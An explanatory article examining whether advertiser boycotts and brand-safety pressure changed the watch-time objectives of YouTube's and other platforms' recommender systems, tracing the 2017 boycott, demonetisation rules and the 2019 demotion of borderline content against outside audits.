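# Do advertiser boycotts and brand-safety pressure correct harmful objectives in AI systems?

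## What advertisers pay for and what the algorithm optimises

In an advertiser boycott, companies, usually several at once, withdraw their advertising from a publisher or platform in protest at what appears there. Since 2017 large companies have pulled ads from YouTube, Facebook and X over extremist videos, hate speech and similar material. Between boycotts they press for much the same things through brand safety, the measures that keep a company's ads away from content that could damage its reputation. These platforms all use recommender systems, AI systems that choose and order the posts or videos each user sees. Critics argue that recommender systems do harm because engineers train them to raise measures such as viewing time, which can conflict with what is good for the viewer or for anyone else. Advertisers supply most of the platforms' money, so they seem well placed to correct this.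 Whether they have corrected the algorithms or mostly moved their own ads depends on the relationship between what they buy and what the algorithms maximise.

### How an ad-funded platform works

People watch YouTube and scroll through Facebook without paying. Other users supply most of the content, a recommender system ranks it, and the platform sells advertisers space before, within and beside it. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue, about 98%, from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). About 3.64 billion people used its apps each day. YouTube earned $11.2 billion from ads in the same quarter, according to Cobb's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), though it also has more than 150 million subscribers to its paid music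 and premium services.

Advertisers buy most of this space through programmatic advertising, an automated process, usually an auction, in which the buyer does not choose each page or video. A company sets a budget, describes the audience it wants and says how much it will bid. When someone who fits that description opens a video, software compares the bids and places the winner's ad in a fraction of a second. The company is paying for that person's attention, and its ad runs with whatever video they are watching.

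Adjacency is the trade's term for an ad appearing next to, before or within a particular piece of content. In *From brand safety to suitability*, the legal scholar Griffin (2023) observes that the industry worried more about brand safety as programmatic buying spread. This makes sense, since a buyer who picks each magazine or programme by hand has less need to worry about where the ads will appear. Adjacency is also the part of the system that an advertiser can most easily check, and a screenshot of a soap ad on a terrorist video can embarrass the advertiser in a way that a ranking formula can't. Viewers who get bad recommendations have no payment to withhold, because they pay nothing.

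### Watch time as an objective

An optimisation objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to increase. For video, the usual example is expected watch time, the number of minutes a user will probably spend on a video if the platform shows it.

YouTube's recommendation system initially relied on clicks, which were a poor guide, according to a 2021 YouTube blog post by Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one misleading thumbnail after another and find only fans talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the drop.

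*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that followed, in which one neural network picks candidates from the whole library and a second ranks them. Adrian Colyer explains in a 2016 blog summary of the same name that the second network learns to predict minutes watched through weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click. The weighted version counts each click in proportion to the time the user then spent watching, and counts each showing without a click once.

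Suppose, for illustration, that YouTube shows a thumbnail 100 times, and five people click and watch for four minutes each. Each click is weighted by minutes watched, so the clicks total 20 and the non-clicks total 95, which gives odds of 20/95, or about 0.21. The actual average watch time is 20 minutes over 100 showings, or 0.20 minutes per showing. When clicks are rare, the odds are close to expected watch time, so ranking videos by the odds is in effect ranking them by expected minutes watched. The target does not depend on whether the video was accurate or whether the viewer was glad to have watched it.

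Other platforms did the same. *Beyond Views* (2017) describes watch time as the central metric for recommendation at both YouTube and Facebook. At the live-streaming site Twitch, the base ranking model predicted only minutes played until engineers added other targets, such as chatting and following a channel. They describe the change in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026).

Watch time is a proxy for both revenue to the platform and value to the viewer, but it tracks revenue better. Longer sessions leave room for more ads, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) simply assumes that video platforms prolong viewing to raise ad revenue. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) traces the gap between watch time and value to the behaviour that clicks and views record, which reflects fast, emotional reactions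 more than considered choices. The paper argues from psychology and does not measure the gap on any platform. Goodrow concedes the point with the example of late nights spent watching random videos instead of learning a language.

An objective is misaligned if pursuing it harms users or third parties because it differs from what they, or the designers, want. A system that recommends slightly too much tennis has an imperfect objective but not a misaligned one, because it harms nobody. Watch time is misaligned where the extra minutes come from material that harms the viewer or leads the viewer to harm others, as a video might if it persuaded someone to refuse treatment for an infectious disease.

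How often this happens is in dispute. Much of the argument concerns borderline content, YouTube's term for content that comes close to breaking its rules. Goodrow reports no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average than others. But an average over all viewers doesn't show how engaging these videos are to the minority who like them, and a personalised system ranks videos for each viewer separately.

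YouTube has also changed its measure. It now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Because few people answer surveys, a model predicts everyone else's ratings. YouTube's Todd Beaupré said in an interview, covered by Search Engine Journal in 2025, that clicks and watch time still matter alongside satisfaction. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, argues that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of people's well-being. Goodrow's post lists the signals but not their weights, so it doesn't show who is right.

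### Four routes from advertisers to content

Advertisers have no direct hand in any of these choices. Griffin identifies four routes by which their concerns reach content all the same.

Meta and TikTok tell advertisers that their main protection is the platforms' general moderation rules, which determine what anyone may post. When Griffin wrote, Meta claimed that Facebook's rules were at least as strict as the "brand safety floor" of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertising-industry body that set shared brand-safety categories from 2019 to 2024. If so, Facebook banned outright everything the industry as a whole considered unsafe.

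Demonetisation rules, by contrast, remove ads, and so ad income, from content but leave it online. This matters most on YouTube, which for years was the only major platform to share ad revenue directly with creators. The rules are based on what makes advertisers uncomfortable rather than on what causes harm. Griffin notes that YouTube's policy ruled out ads on discussion of war, death or tragedy, and cites an investigation in which videos with words like "gay" lost their ads while otherwise identical videos kept them.

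Individual advertisers can also exclude particular pages or kinds of content, or choose among tiers of risk, which YouTube calls "limited", "standard" and "expanded". Platforms generally start advertisers in the middle tier, and Griffin expects most to stay there. If they do, a video outside that tier loses so many potential advertisers that it may fare much as if the platform had demonetised it.

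The remaining route is indirect influence on recommendations and design, which matters most for whether advertisers correct a harmful objective. A platform that depends on advertising has reason to promote what advertisers like, which has historically meant cheerful, uncontroversial, family-friendly material. The evidence for this influence is thin, and Griffin judges it inconclusive. YouTube has denied that demonetisation affects recommendations, while Jörg Sprave, who founded a union for YouTube creators, found the two closely correlated in his own case. Both could be right, because a platform might separately demote the same kinds of content that it demonetises.

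### Five levels of change

Griffin's routes describe how advertiser pressure reaches a platform. The following scale sorts the platform's possible responses by how close they come to changing the ranking itself.

| Level of change | What the platform alters | Griffin's route | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad placement | Which ads run beside which content | Settings for individual advertisers | None |
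| 2. Demonetisation | Whether content earns ad income | Demonetisation rules | None directly |
| 3. Removal | Whether content stays online | General moderation rules | Fewer items to rank, by the same rule |
| 4. Demotion in recommendations | The score of certain content | Indirect influence | Those items fall |
| 5. Change of objective | The quantity the system maximises | Indirect influence | Any item may rise or fall |

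Only demotion and a change of objective change how the algorithm ranks videos. Removal keeps a video out of recommendations, but the system ranks the remaining videos as before. Demonetisation can have a slower effect, since creators who lose income may stop making that kind of video, leaving the algorithm less of it to promote.

The scale measures how far the pressure reached, so a higher level is not always a better outcome. Taking down a terrorist group's recruitment video may prevent more harm than slightly adjusting the objective.

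### Two videos: an illustration

In this invented example, a recommender ranks two videos by expected watch time. Video A has an expected watch time of 12 minutes, and a classifier (software that sorts content into categories) gives it a 0.9 probability of being borderline. Video B has an expected watch time of 9 minutes and a 0.05 probability of being borderline.

The system puts A first. Advertisers complain, and the platform removes ads from A. This solves the advertisers' problem, but A still has 12 minutes against B's 9, so it stays first and the same people see it.

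Suppose instead that the platform subtracts 5 times the borderline probability from each score:

- Video A: 12 − 5 × 0.9 = 7.5
- Video B: 9 − 5 × 0.05 = 8.75

B now ranks above A, though any penalty multiplier below about 3.5 would have left A ahead. The system still maximises minutes, subject to the penalty. Between two videos that are equally likely to be borderline, the one with the longer expected view always ranks higher. For example, a third video that was as likely to be borderline as A, but held viewers for 14 minutes, would score 9.5 and rank above both.

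Real systems have this structure. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the method behind YouTube's ranking as a constrained problem of maximising a primary objective, long-term user satisfaction, while keeping each secondary objective above a floor. The method multiplies the secondary terms by weights and adds them to the primary one, as the example does with its negative term for borderline content. It uses the weights that disturb the primary objective least while still meeting the constraints.

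If the platform instead replaced its objective with valued watch time, and half of A's viewing but 80% of B's would earn four or five stars, A would score 6 and B 7.2 without any penalty. This would still miss some harms, because it measures only the viewer's satisfaction and some harms fall on other people. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore demotes borderline videos as well as measuring satisfaction.

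Removing ads would change the ranking by itself only if the system maximised ad revenue directly. A's 12 minutes would then be worth nothing, and B would immediately rank above it. Griffin writes that platforms design their recommendation algorithms to maximise ad revenue, but the Google engineers' papers describe watch time and satisfaction as the targets. On the engineers' description, demonetisation affects the ranking only if people at the company decide that it should. They have a financial motive to do so. Goodrow calls each borderline video watched a lost opportunity to earn money.

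### Telling what a boycott caused

When a platform changes its algorithm after a boycott, the boycott may have caused the change, or the platform may have been about to make it anyway. To judge which is more likely, it helps to look at the timing, other possible causes, how much revenue the platform lost, and whether the change lasted.

Timing can show that a boycott did not cause a change more easily than it can show that it did. YouTube stopped recommending racy and violent videos in 2011, demoted sensational tabloid content in 2015, and in 2016 began to keep videos that might show minors in risky situations out of recommendations. These changes all came before the large boycott of 2017, so YouTube did not need one to start demoting content. It may not have needed outside pressure of any kind. Goodrow reports that demoting tabloid-style content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half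 months, so a company might make that change to serve its existing objective.

Besides advertisers, the main possible causes of a platform's changes are the press, governments and the platform's own staff. In the post, Goodrow lists concerns about borderline content from advertisers, the public, the press and policy makers, without saying which counted most. Governments can force changes that advertisers have not obtained. In August 2026 a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement in which Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. If the court approves it, users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and the option of a feed without personalisation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American reported. When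 a lawsuit and a boycott overlap, the order of events alone cannot show that advertisers caused a change.

The financial effect of a boycott depends on how much of a platform's revenue the boycotters supply. A hypothetical advertiser that spends $10 million a quarter with Meta supplies about 0.016% of the company's ad revenue, and a hundred such advertisers supply 1.6%. A platform can also lose money to a boycott while its total revenue rises. If YouTube's ad revenue would otherwise have grown by 9%, and a boycott reduced that higher total by 3%, revenue would still grow by nearly 6%. Boycotts can also work through bad publicity, which Griffin notes hurt Meta more than financial losses did in the 2020 boycott of Facebook. In such a case the boycott may still bring about change, but it does so through public attention, and quietly withdrawing the same sum might achieve nothing.

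How long a change lasts shows whether the platform adopted a new aim or only made a concession until advertisers came back. Managers can openly reverse a policy, but a penalty inside a ranking system can also weaken without anyone deciding that it should. Wu and colleagues found that when they used fixed weights for their objectives, adding a feature or altering the model often shifted the balance between those objectives, and they had to search for new weights. They built a system that resets the weights automatically. Without such adjustments, a demotion that worked in the month after a boycott could weaken as engineers improved other parts of the system.

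## YouTube in 2017: advertisers leave over extremist videos

In early 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known organisations were running with extremist videos on YouTube. According to Estienne's *Google ad boycott could aim ire at ad-serving software* (2017), the newspaper found promotions for BBC programmes alongside videos from David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan member, and Wagdi Ghoneim, an Islamist preacher whom Britain had banned for inciting hatred. The newspaper also found more than 200 antisemitic videos. When it anonymously reported some of them, Google, which owns YouTube, left six online past the European Union's 24-hour deadline.

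Software had placed the ads, so the advertisers had not chosen these videos. But YouTube gave creators 55% of the revenue from ads shown before their videos, according to Huddleston's *YouTube Is Making it Harder for Fake Channels to Make Ad Money* (2017). A company whose ad ran before an extremist's video could therefore be paying the extremist.

On 16 March the Guardian reported that it had withdrawn its advertising from Google and YouTube. The British government, which had found its ads in similar places, suspended them and summoned Google to the Cabinet Office. The BBC, McDonald's UK and the British arm of the advertising agency Havas also pulled out. MarTech's *Timeline* reports that Google first responded on 17 March, when its UK managing director promised advertisers more control, and that its head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa apologised at an industry conference on 20 March.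 That week the boycott reached the United States, where AT&T, Verizon, Starbucks, Dish and Pepsi withdrew.

### How much money left

The boycott included about 250 advertisers at its height, according to Liedtke's *YouTube ad boycott could spell trouble for Alphabet's Google* (2017), an Associated Press report. That number overstates how many stopped buying. Todd Krizelman, who ran the advertising-data company MediaRadar, checked what the brands most often named in the press had done. *Did angry advertisers really boycott YouTube?* (Krizelman, 2017) reports that Starbucks, Dish and Pepsi stopped abruptly in April, while General Motors, Johnson & Johnson and Walmart kept advertising. General Motors moved its ads to YouTube's home page, where they would not run with any particular video. Johnson & Johnson paused in late March, was buying again in April and then announced a new partnership with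 YouTube. Liedtke lists both Johnson & Johnson and Walmart as boycotters.

MediaRadar also saw more national brands on YouTube's "Preferred" channels, a package of its most popular ones. Much of the money therefore moved within YouTube, though Krizelman's check can't show how much, because it covered only a handful of brands and gave no dollar amounts. In late April AT&T, Verizon and the television company FX Networks were still boycotting. AT&T and Verizon had another possible motive, since both were building ad networks to compete with Google's.

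An analyst at RBC Capital Markets estimated that the boycott would cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, between $300 million and $1.5 billion in 2017. That was 0.3% to 1.7% of the revenue investors expected Alphabet to report that year, about $87 billion after commissions. Morgan Stanley's "draconian" scenario was a loss of perhaps 1%.

The threat was larger for YouTube alone. The research firm eMarketer had forecast that YouTube's ad revenue, after commissions, would grow by 26% to $7 billion, an increase of about $1.4 billion. A loss equal to RBC's upper estimate would have erased that growth if it had fallen entirely on YouTube, but the estimate also covered video ads that Google placed on other sites.

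Alphabet's revenue for the first quarter rose 22% to $24.8 billion, and its profit rose 29% to $5.4 billion. These results are weak evidence of the boycott's effect, because the large American brands left about a week before the quarter ended. Alphabet did not disclose YouTube's revenue at the time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that YouTube's growth was still "extraordinary" but gave no figures.

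Judging by the share price, investors seem to have soon stopped worrying. Alphabet lost slightly more than $20 billion in market value in the week the boycott reached America, but Krizelman noted that by 10 May its shares had risen by more than $100 each. Google still had reason to act, because the boycott could have grown and the bad publicity was already hurting it. Pichai said the company had held "thousands and thousands" of conversations with advertisers.

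### YouTube's responses, March 2017 to January 2018

| Date | Response | Level of change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2017 | Safer default settings, easier channel exclusions, stricter rules on which content carries ads | 1 (ad placement) and 2 (demonetisation) |
| 6 April 2017 | No ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views | 2 (demonetisation) |
| 18 June 2017 | Four steps against terrorism, including faster removal and a plan to stop recommending some permitted videos | 2, 3 (removal) and 4 (demotion) |
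| August 2017 onwards | Restrictions on some supremacist and inflammatory religious videos | 2 and 4 |
| November 2017 | Wider removal of videos featuring designated terrorists | 3 |
| January 2018 | Higher audience threshold for ads, human review of top channels, three tiers of suitability | 1 and 2 |

Google announced its first changes five days after the Guardian's report. In *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017), its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, apologised to advertisers and said their ads would by default run only on content that met a higher standard of brand safety. Advertisers could opt in to riskier material, and could exclude a site or channel from all their campaigns at once. Google would also hire more reviewers and remove ads from more hateful content. These changes all concerned ads, but Schindler added that YouTube was also taking a "hard look" at which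 videos it allowed at all.

YouTube's new controls let advertisers exclude five broad categories of content by ticking a box, according to *The algorithmic dance* (Kumar, 2019). One category, "Sensitive social issues", covered news commentary and war documentaries as well as more inflammatory material. YouTube also refunded some advertisers for ads that had already run.

The 10,000-view threshold followed in April. YouTube (2017) told creators that the threshold would give it enough information to check whether a channel followed its rules. Huddleston reported that it was aimed at channels that copied other people's videos to make money, rather than at the extremist videos that had angered advertisers. The threshold could serve both purposes, and YouTube may have been planning it before the boycott. In May Google made another change, extending a system for removing ads from individual web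 pages to all violations of its publisher policies. It had started work on that technology in 2015, well before the boycott, and had been testing it since autumn 2016, according to MarTech.

In January 2018 YouTube again raised the threshold for carrying ads, this time to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time in the past year. A channel could have met the old threshold with about 83 hours in total, since a view required at least 30 seconds of watching. YouTube (2018) told creators that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. In a parallel announcement, Google (2018) told advertisers that the remaining channels supplied more than 95% of YouTube's advertising reach. It also promised them human review of the "Preferred" channels and a choice of three suitability tiers.

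This rule sorted channels by size, so it removed ads from a very large number of videos that nobody had found harmful. It also made income depend on watch time, which YouTube had long designed its recommender to maximise. Creators just below the threshold had an extra reason to keep people watching for longer. YouTube has since announced a higher threshold for new applicants: 8,000 hours of watch time, or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days.

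The March boycott was only one cause of the 2018 rules. A second large boycott followed in November 2017, and scandals involving two of YouTube's biggest stars brought further scrutiny. YouTube acknowledged in the same announcement that a single large channel could affect how advertisers saw the whole site.

### What the August measure did to recommendations

Only one of these responses directly changed what YouTube recommended. Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, announced it in June in a Financial Times article, which the company republished as *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online*. Walker promised better software for finding terrorist videos, 50 more expert organisations to report them, and wider use of a system that directs potential Islamic State recruits to videos rebutting its propaganda. The fourth step covered videos that did not clearly break the rules, such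 as those with inflammatory religious or supremacist content. YouTube would put them behind a warning, stop recommending them, and allow no ads or comments on them.

On 1 August YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* explained how the company would apply the restrictions that Walker had described. If users flagged a video as hate speech or violent extremism, and YouTube found that it broke no rule but contained "controversial religious or supremacist content", YouTube would leave it online with those restrictions. It would also remove the video's likes and suggested videos. The restrictions would reach desktop computers within weeks and mobile devices soon afterwards. In October YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online* reported that the restrictions were in force and "working as intended".

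This was the most extreme form of demotion, since a restricted video could not appear in recommendations at all. But it applied to individual videos and did not change how the system scored the rest. Suppose Video A, from the earlier illustration, was a supremacist video with an expected watch time of 12 minutes. Once YouTube restricted it, its expected watch time could no longer get it recommended. A nearly identical video that nobody had flagged would keep its score and could take A's place.

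The category was also narrow. It covered only supremacist and inflammatory religious content, so the measure did not apply to videos that promoted a fake cure or claimed that the Earth is flat. YouTube did not announce a broader reduction in recommendations of borderline content until 2019. None of the measures it announced in 2017 changed the optimisation objective.

YouTube also did not publish how many videos it restricted or how often it had previously recommended them. It did report that by October its software was finding 83% of the videos it removed for violent extremism before any person flagged them, up from 75% in August.

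### Advertisers, terrorist attacks and the British government

Advertisers may have contributed to the August measure. Schindler had promised them a review of YouTube's content rules three months before Walker's announcement, and Digital Trends attributed the measure partly to advertisers leaving. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, pointed to pressure from both regulators and advertisers in *Under Fire From EU Regulators and Advertisers, Google Discusses Fighting Terrorism Online*. Both are outsiders' judgements, based largely on the order of events.

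The content of the measure suggests that governments influenced it more than advertisers did. Once YouTube had removed the ads from a video, no advertiser could appear beside it, so taking the video out of recommendations did nothing more to keep ads away from it. That step would matter to someone who feared that the video might radicalise viewers. In March the prime minister's office had said that social media companies had a responsibility to make sure such material "is not disseminated", according to Verdict.

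Terrorist attacks made that demand more urgent. An attacker killed people at Westminster on 22 March, a suicide bomber struck the Manchester Arena on 22 May, and three men attacked London Bridge on 3 June, about two weeks before Walker's article. *Google promises YouTube crackdown on online extremism* (2017), an Associated Press report carried by Inquirer Technology, described the announcement as coming amid growing criticism of the internet's role in mass violence. Walker wrote about terrorism throughout, said that Google was working with governments and law enforcement, and never mentioned advertisers. His emphasis is weak evidence of Google's motive, since a company would rather say it is fighting terrorism than trying to win back customers.

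Commercial and political pressure are especially hard to separate in the British government's case, because it withdrew its own advertising, as any customer could, and also had the power to summon executives and propose laws. The timing doesn't separate them either, since the Westminster attack came the day before many of the American withdrawals.

The March changes were probably a response to advertisers, since they addressed a specific complaint within days and gave advertisers controls they had lacked. The changes to removal and recommendations more likely owed much to the attacks and to governments, with the boycott adding pressure. In November YouTube widened its removals again to cover videos featuring people and groups that the American or British government had designated as terrorist, even when the videos showed no violence or hate speech. The Next Web (2017) linked that decision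 to government pressure.

### No measurement from before and after

No published study appears to compare YouTube's recommendations before and after March 2017, which researchers would need to do to find out whether the boycott improved them. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) identifies an audit by Hussein and colleagues as the first of its kind on YouTube. That audit examined the top five recommendations for topics such as the moon landing and the 9/11 attacks, but it came after the boycott. Another team later repeated it and found that recommendations on 9/11 had got worse. Outsiders can't now make a similar comparison for the boycott, because they can't recreate what YouTube was recommending in 2016.

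Rasskazova's *Advertiser-friendly production?* (2025) uses data from before and after the boycott, covering 34.9 million videos that 81,963 channels uploaded between January 2016 and September 2019. The study examines the number of videos, their length and their keywords, so it can show changes in what creators uploaded but not in how the algorithm treated it.

Without a baseline, nobody outside the company can say whether viewers received fewer extremist recommendations after the boycott. Engineers may also have changed the ranking without announcing it. Even if data showed a fall in these recommendations, it would be hard to attribute to advertisers, because the attacks, government pressure and YouTube's routine changes to its system could also have contributed.

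### What demonetisation did to creators

Demonetisation could also change what creators made, and therefore which videos YouTube could recommend. Creators called the period the "Adpocalypse". Some lost up to 80% of their daily income, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTubers warn*, though such reports don't show what happened to the average channel.

Kumar's study, which draws on YouTube's policies and on interviews and public statements from creators, documents a good deal of accidental harm. Nick Schade, who makes videos about building kayaks, repeatedly lost ads over the name of a technique, "strip built", apparently because software associated the word "strip" with undressing. The flag disappeared whenever he removed the word from a title. David Pakman, who ran a political show with more than half a million subscribers, began choosing the words in titles and descriptions more carefully.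 Small channels had less recourse. If a channel had 10,000 subscribers or fewer, a demonetised video needed 1,000 views within a week to qualify for human review.

In these cases, creators adapted to a classifier, sometimes only by changing their wording. Kumar argues that the pressure also pushed YouTube towards bland, family-friendly material, and the creators' accounts make this plausible. But Kumar did not sample creators at random, and those with grievances had more reason to speak up.

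Kumar also gives more detail on Jörg Sprave's claim that YouTube stopped promoting his demonetised videos. In Sprave's statistics for a 90-day period, views fell when a video lost its ads and recovered when YouTube restored them. A YouTube engineer said that the recommendation system received no information about ads. Company representatives later told Sprave that the "underlying reason" for restricting ads was also used in search and recommendations.

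Kumar thinks the timing is too exact for two separate systems. But if both systems used the same label, a reviewer who corrected it would restore the ads and the recommendations together, even if the recommender used no revenue data. In that case, a judgement about what suits advertisers, or something close to it, would already be affecting the ranking. One creator's statistics can't show which explanation is right, particularly when he chose which ones to publish.

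In a larger audit, *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022) found that YouTube rarely demonetised videos after their creators had made them public. Its demonetisation decisions were associated with a channel's size and a video's topic, in ways the researchers could not fully explain. Demonetisation also appeared to sharply slow the growth of smaller channels.

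*Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) tested whether conspiracy videos carried ads by visiting them repeatedly. Because 95% of videos showed an ad within ten visits, one that showed none after 30 had very probably lost its ads. The researchers found such videos on 182 channels that carried ads on other videos. Conspiracy videos that did have ads showed one on only about 20% of visits, against almost 50% for a comparison group. Demonetisation therefore affected some conspiracy videos, but many still earned money.

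The conspiracy videos with ads averaged 42,776 views, and those without averaged 11,811. This gap does not show that YouTube hid demonetised videos, because the 2018 rules barred small channels from carrying ads. Videos without ads would have had fewer views on average even if the recommender had treated every video alike.

The clearest evidence on what creators did next comes from the same 1,000-subscriber threshold. In *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023) studied 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers. Channels just below the threshold lost their ads, while otherwise similar channels just above it could keep them. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates the jump in an outcome at the cut-off. They found no significant differences between the two groups before the rule change.

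In the six months afterwards, creators who had lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month, a large drop given that the average channel uploaded 3.2. The share of viewer ratings that were likes was 4.8 percentage points lower, though this result was only weakly significant. The creators also used about 25 fewer distinct keywords a month. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of diversity, but some of the decline would follow from uploading fewer videos.

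This shows that losing even a small income, along with YouTube partner status, can reduce the supply of videos. It doesn't show that the supply of harmful videos fell, since these creators lost their ads because their channels were small. The result also may not apply to extremists, who may care more about spreading a message than about earning money.

Creators could also look for income elsewhere, such as on Patreon, where supporters pay them a monthly subscription. *YouTube “Adpocalypse”* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023) models creators who each divide a fixed amount of effort between the two sites. Each unit of effort on YouTube earns the same amount, r, while each additional unit on Patreon earns less than the one before. The first unit on Patreon earns about ρ, and after e units the return has fallen to ρ − e. The creator works on Patreon until the returns are equal, which happens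 at e = ρ − r. If ρ is 10 and r is 7, the creator puts 3 units into Patreon. If demonetisation cuts r to 5, the creator moves 2 more units from YouTube to Patreon.

The researchers then tested this on more than 11,000 creators in Patreon's video category, from August 2017 to August 2018. They compared creators who linked to YouTube with those who never did, before and after YouTube announced tougher enforcement in December 2017. Relative to the others, the YouTube creators gained about 13% more paying supporters and 14% more income on Patreon, and published about 8% more posts there. The number of supporters may have started rising slightly before December, perhaps because creators expected the tougher enforcement.

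Andres and colleagues also used software to score the toxicity of post titles. Total toxicity on Patreon rose by about 9% for the YouTube creators relative to the others, while the average per post did not change significantly. They conclude that toxicity migrated from YouTube to Patreon, but their data show only that the creators published more posts on Patreon, with titles about as toxic as before. They did not measure toxicity on YouTube, so it is unclear whether the extra posts replaced videos that YouTube would otherwise have recommended or added to them.

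## YouTube in 2019: the recommendation algorithm changes

On 25 January 2019, almost two years after the first large boycott, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos that promote a fake cure for a serious illness, claim that the Earth is flat, or make plainly false claims about events such as the 9/11 attacks. The August 2017 restrictions had covered only supremacist and inflammatory religious videos. The new category was much wider, though YouTube expected it to include less than 1% of videos on the site.

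The videos would stay online and appear in search, and YouTube might still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The company started with a very small set of videos in the United States and planned to add other countries as its systems became more accurate.

### How reviewers' ratings reach the ranking

YouTube also uses outside evaluators to rate a sample of videos, because clicks and watch time don't measure whether a video is true. The evaluators follow the public guidelines that Google uses for search results, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*.

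YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a post from December 2019, explains that each of these videos receives up to nine opinions from evaluators, and that doctors assess claims about medical treatments. The evaluators consider whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, among other things. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. It then trains models to imitate the evaluators and runs those models on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The recommender demotes videos that the models classify as borderline.

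Evaluators also judge how authoritative a news or science video is, partly from the speaker's expertise and reputation, and the system promotes the videos that score well. YouTube wrote in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) that someone watching a video that came close to breaking its rules, for example, might now see more videos from top news channels in the "watch next" panel.

This is demotion, the fourth of the five levels of change, and works much like the penalty in the earlier two-video example. Goodrow explained in a 2021 post for YouTube that the company's responsibility to society can override clicks, watch time, surveys and likes, but he did not give the size of the penalty.

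### What YouTube reported

In June 2019 YouTube announced that American views of this content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50%. In December it reported that American watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. That figure compared four weeks in September and October with January, and YouTube attributed the fall to more than 30 separate changes.

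The 50% figure counts views and the 70% figure counts minutes, so the difference between them doesn't show that the policy became more effective between June and the autumn, although it may have.

Neither figure measures the fall in total viewing of borderline videos. Suppose Americans had been watching 100 hours of them, 40 of which came from non-subscribed recommendations. A 70% fall in those 40 hours would remove 28 hours and leave 72, if people watched as much as before by other routes. YouTube did not publish the real volumes, but it said that borderline content and harmful misinformation together made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, less than meditation videos. That can still be a lot of video. Bloomberg reported that YouTube reached a billion hours of viewing a day in October 2016, and 0.1% of that is a million hours.

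YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline and did not publish a list of them, so outsiders could not check its figures directly.

### An outside measurement

The most detailed independent evidence comes from *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). Guillaume Chaslot is a former Google engineer who worked on recommendations and became a critic of them. HuffPost reported that he publicly applauded the January change.

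The researchers started with 250 of the most-subscribed English-language channels and repeatedly added whichever new channel YouTube recommended most often alongside them, until they had 12,000. They kept a cluster of 1,103 news and information channels and added 43 by hand. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each channel and collected the first 20 "watch next" recommendations. They analysed the 1,000 most-recommended videos each day, a total of more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months.

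A classifier then estimated the probability that each video promoted a conspiracy theory. It used the transcript, the title and description, and the top 200 comments, and gave the most weight to the wording of the comments. The researchers checked it against 340 videos they had labelled by hand. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. To allow for false alarms, they counted a recommendation of a video that scored 0.7 as 0.7 of a conspiratorial recommendation. They ignored scores below 0.5, so their totals are probably too low.

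By this measure, the conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June, about 70% below the peak. Faddoul and colleagues judged YouTube's claims mostly consistent with their data.

A second series gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos, which comes closer to what people saw. On this measure, conspiratorial recommendations peaked at about 6%, reached their low in May 2019 and then rose steadily. By the end of the study, they were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced its policy.

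A change in which channels supplied the conspiratorial recommendations helps explain the rebound. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of these recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed conspiratorial videos with legitimate ones. The researchers suspected that YouTube had exempted the five channels from demotion, but could not see inside the system to confirm it.

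The researchers suggested other reasons for the rebound. Creators might have learned to evade the classifier, YouTube might have been replacing manual decisions with automatic ones, or it might have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Only the last would mean that YouTube had retreated for commercial reasons, and the data cannot distinguish it from the others. Whatever the reason, demoting one set of channels left room for another to gain, as one would expect if the rest of the ranking worked as before.

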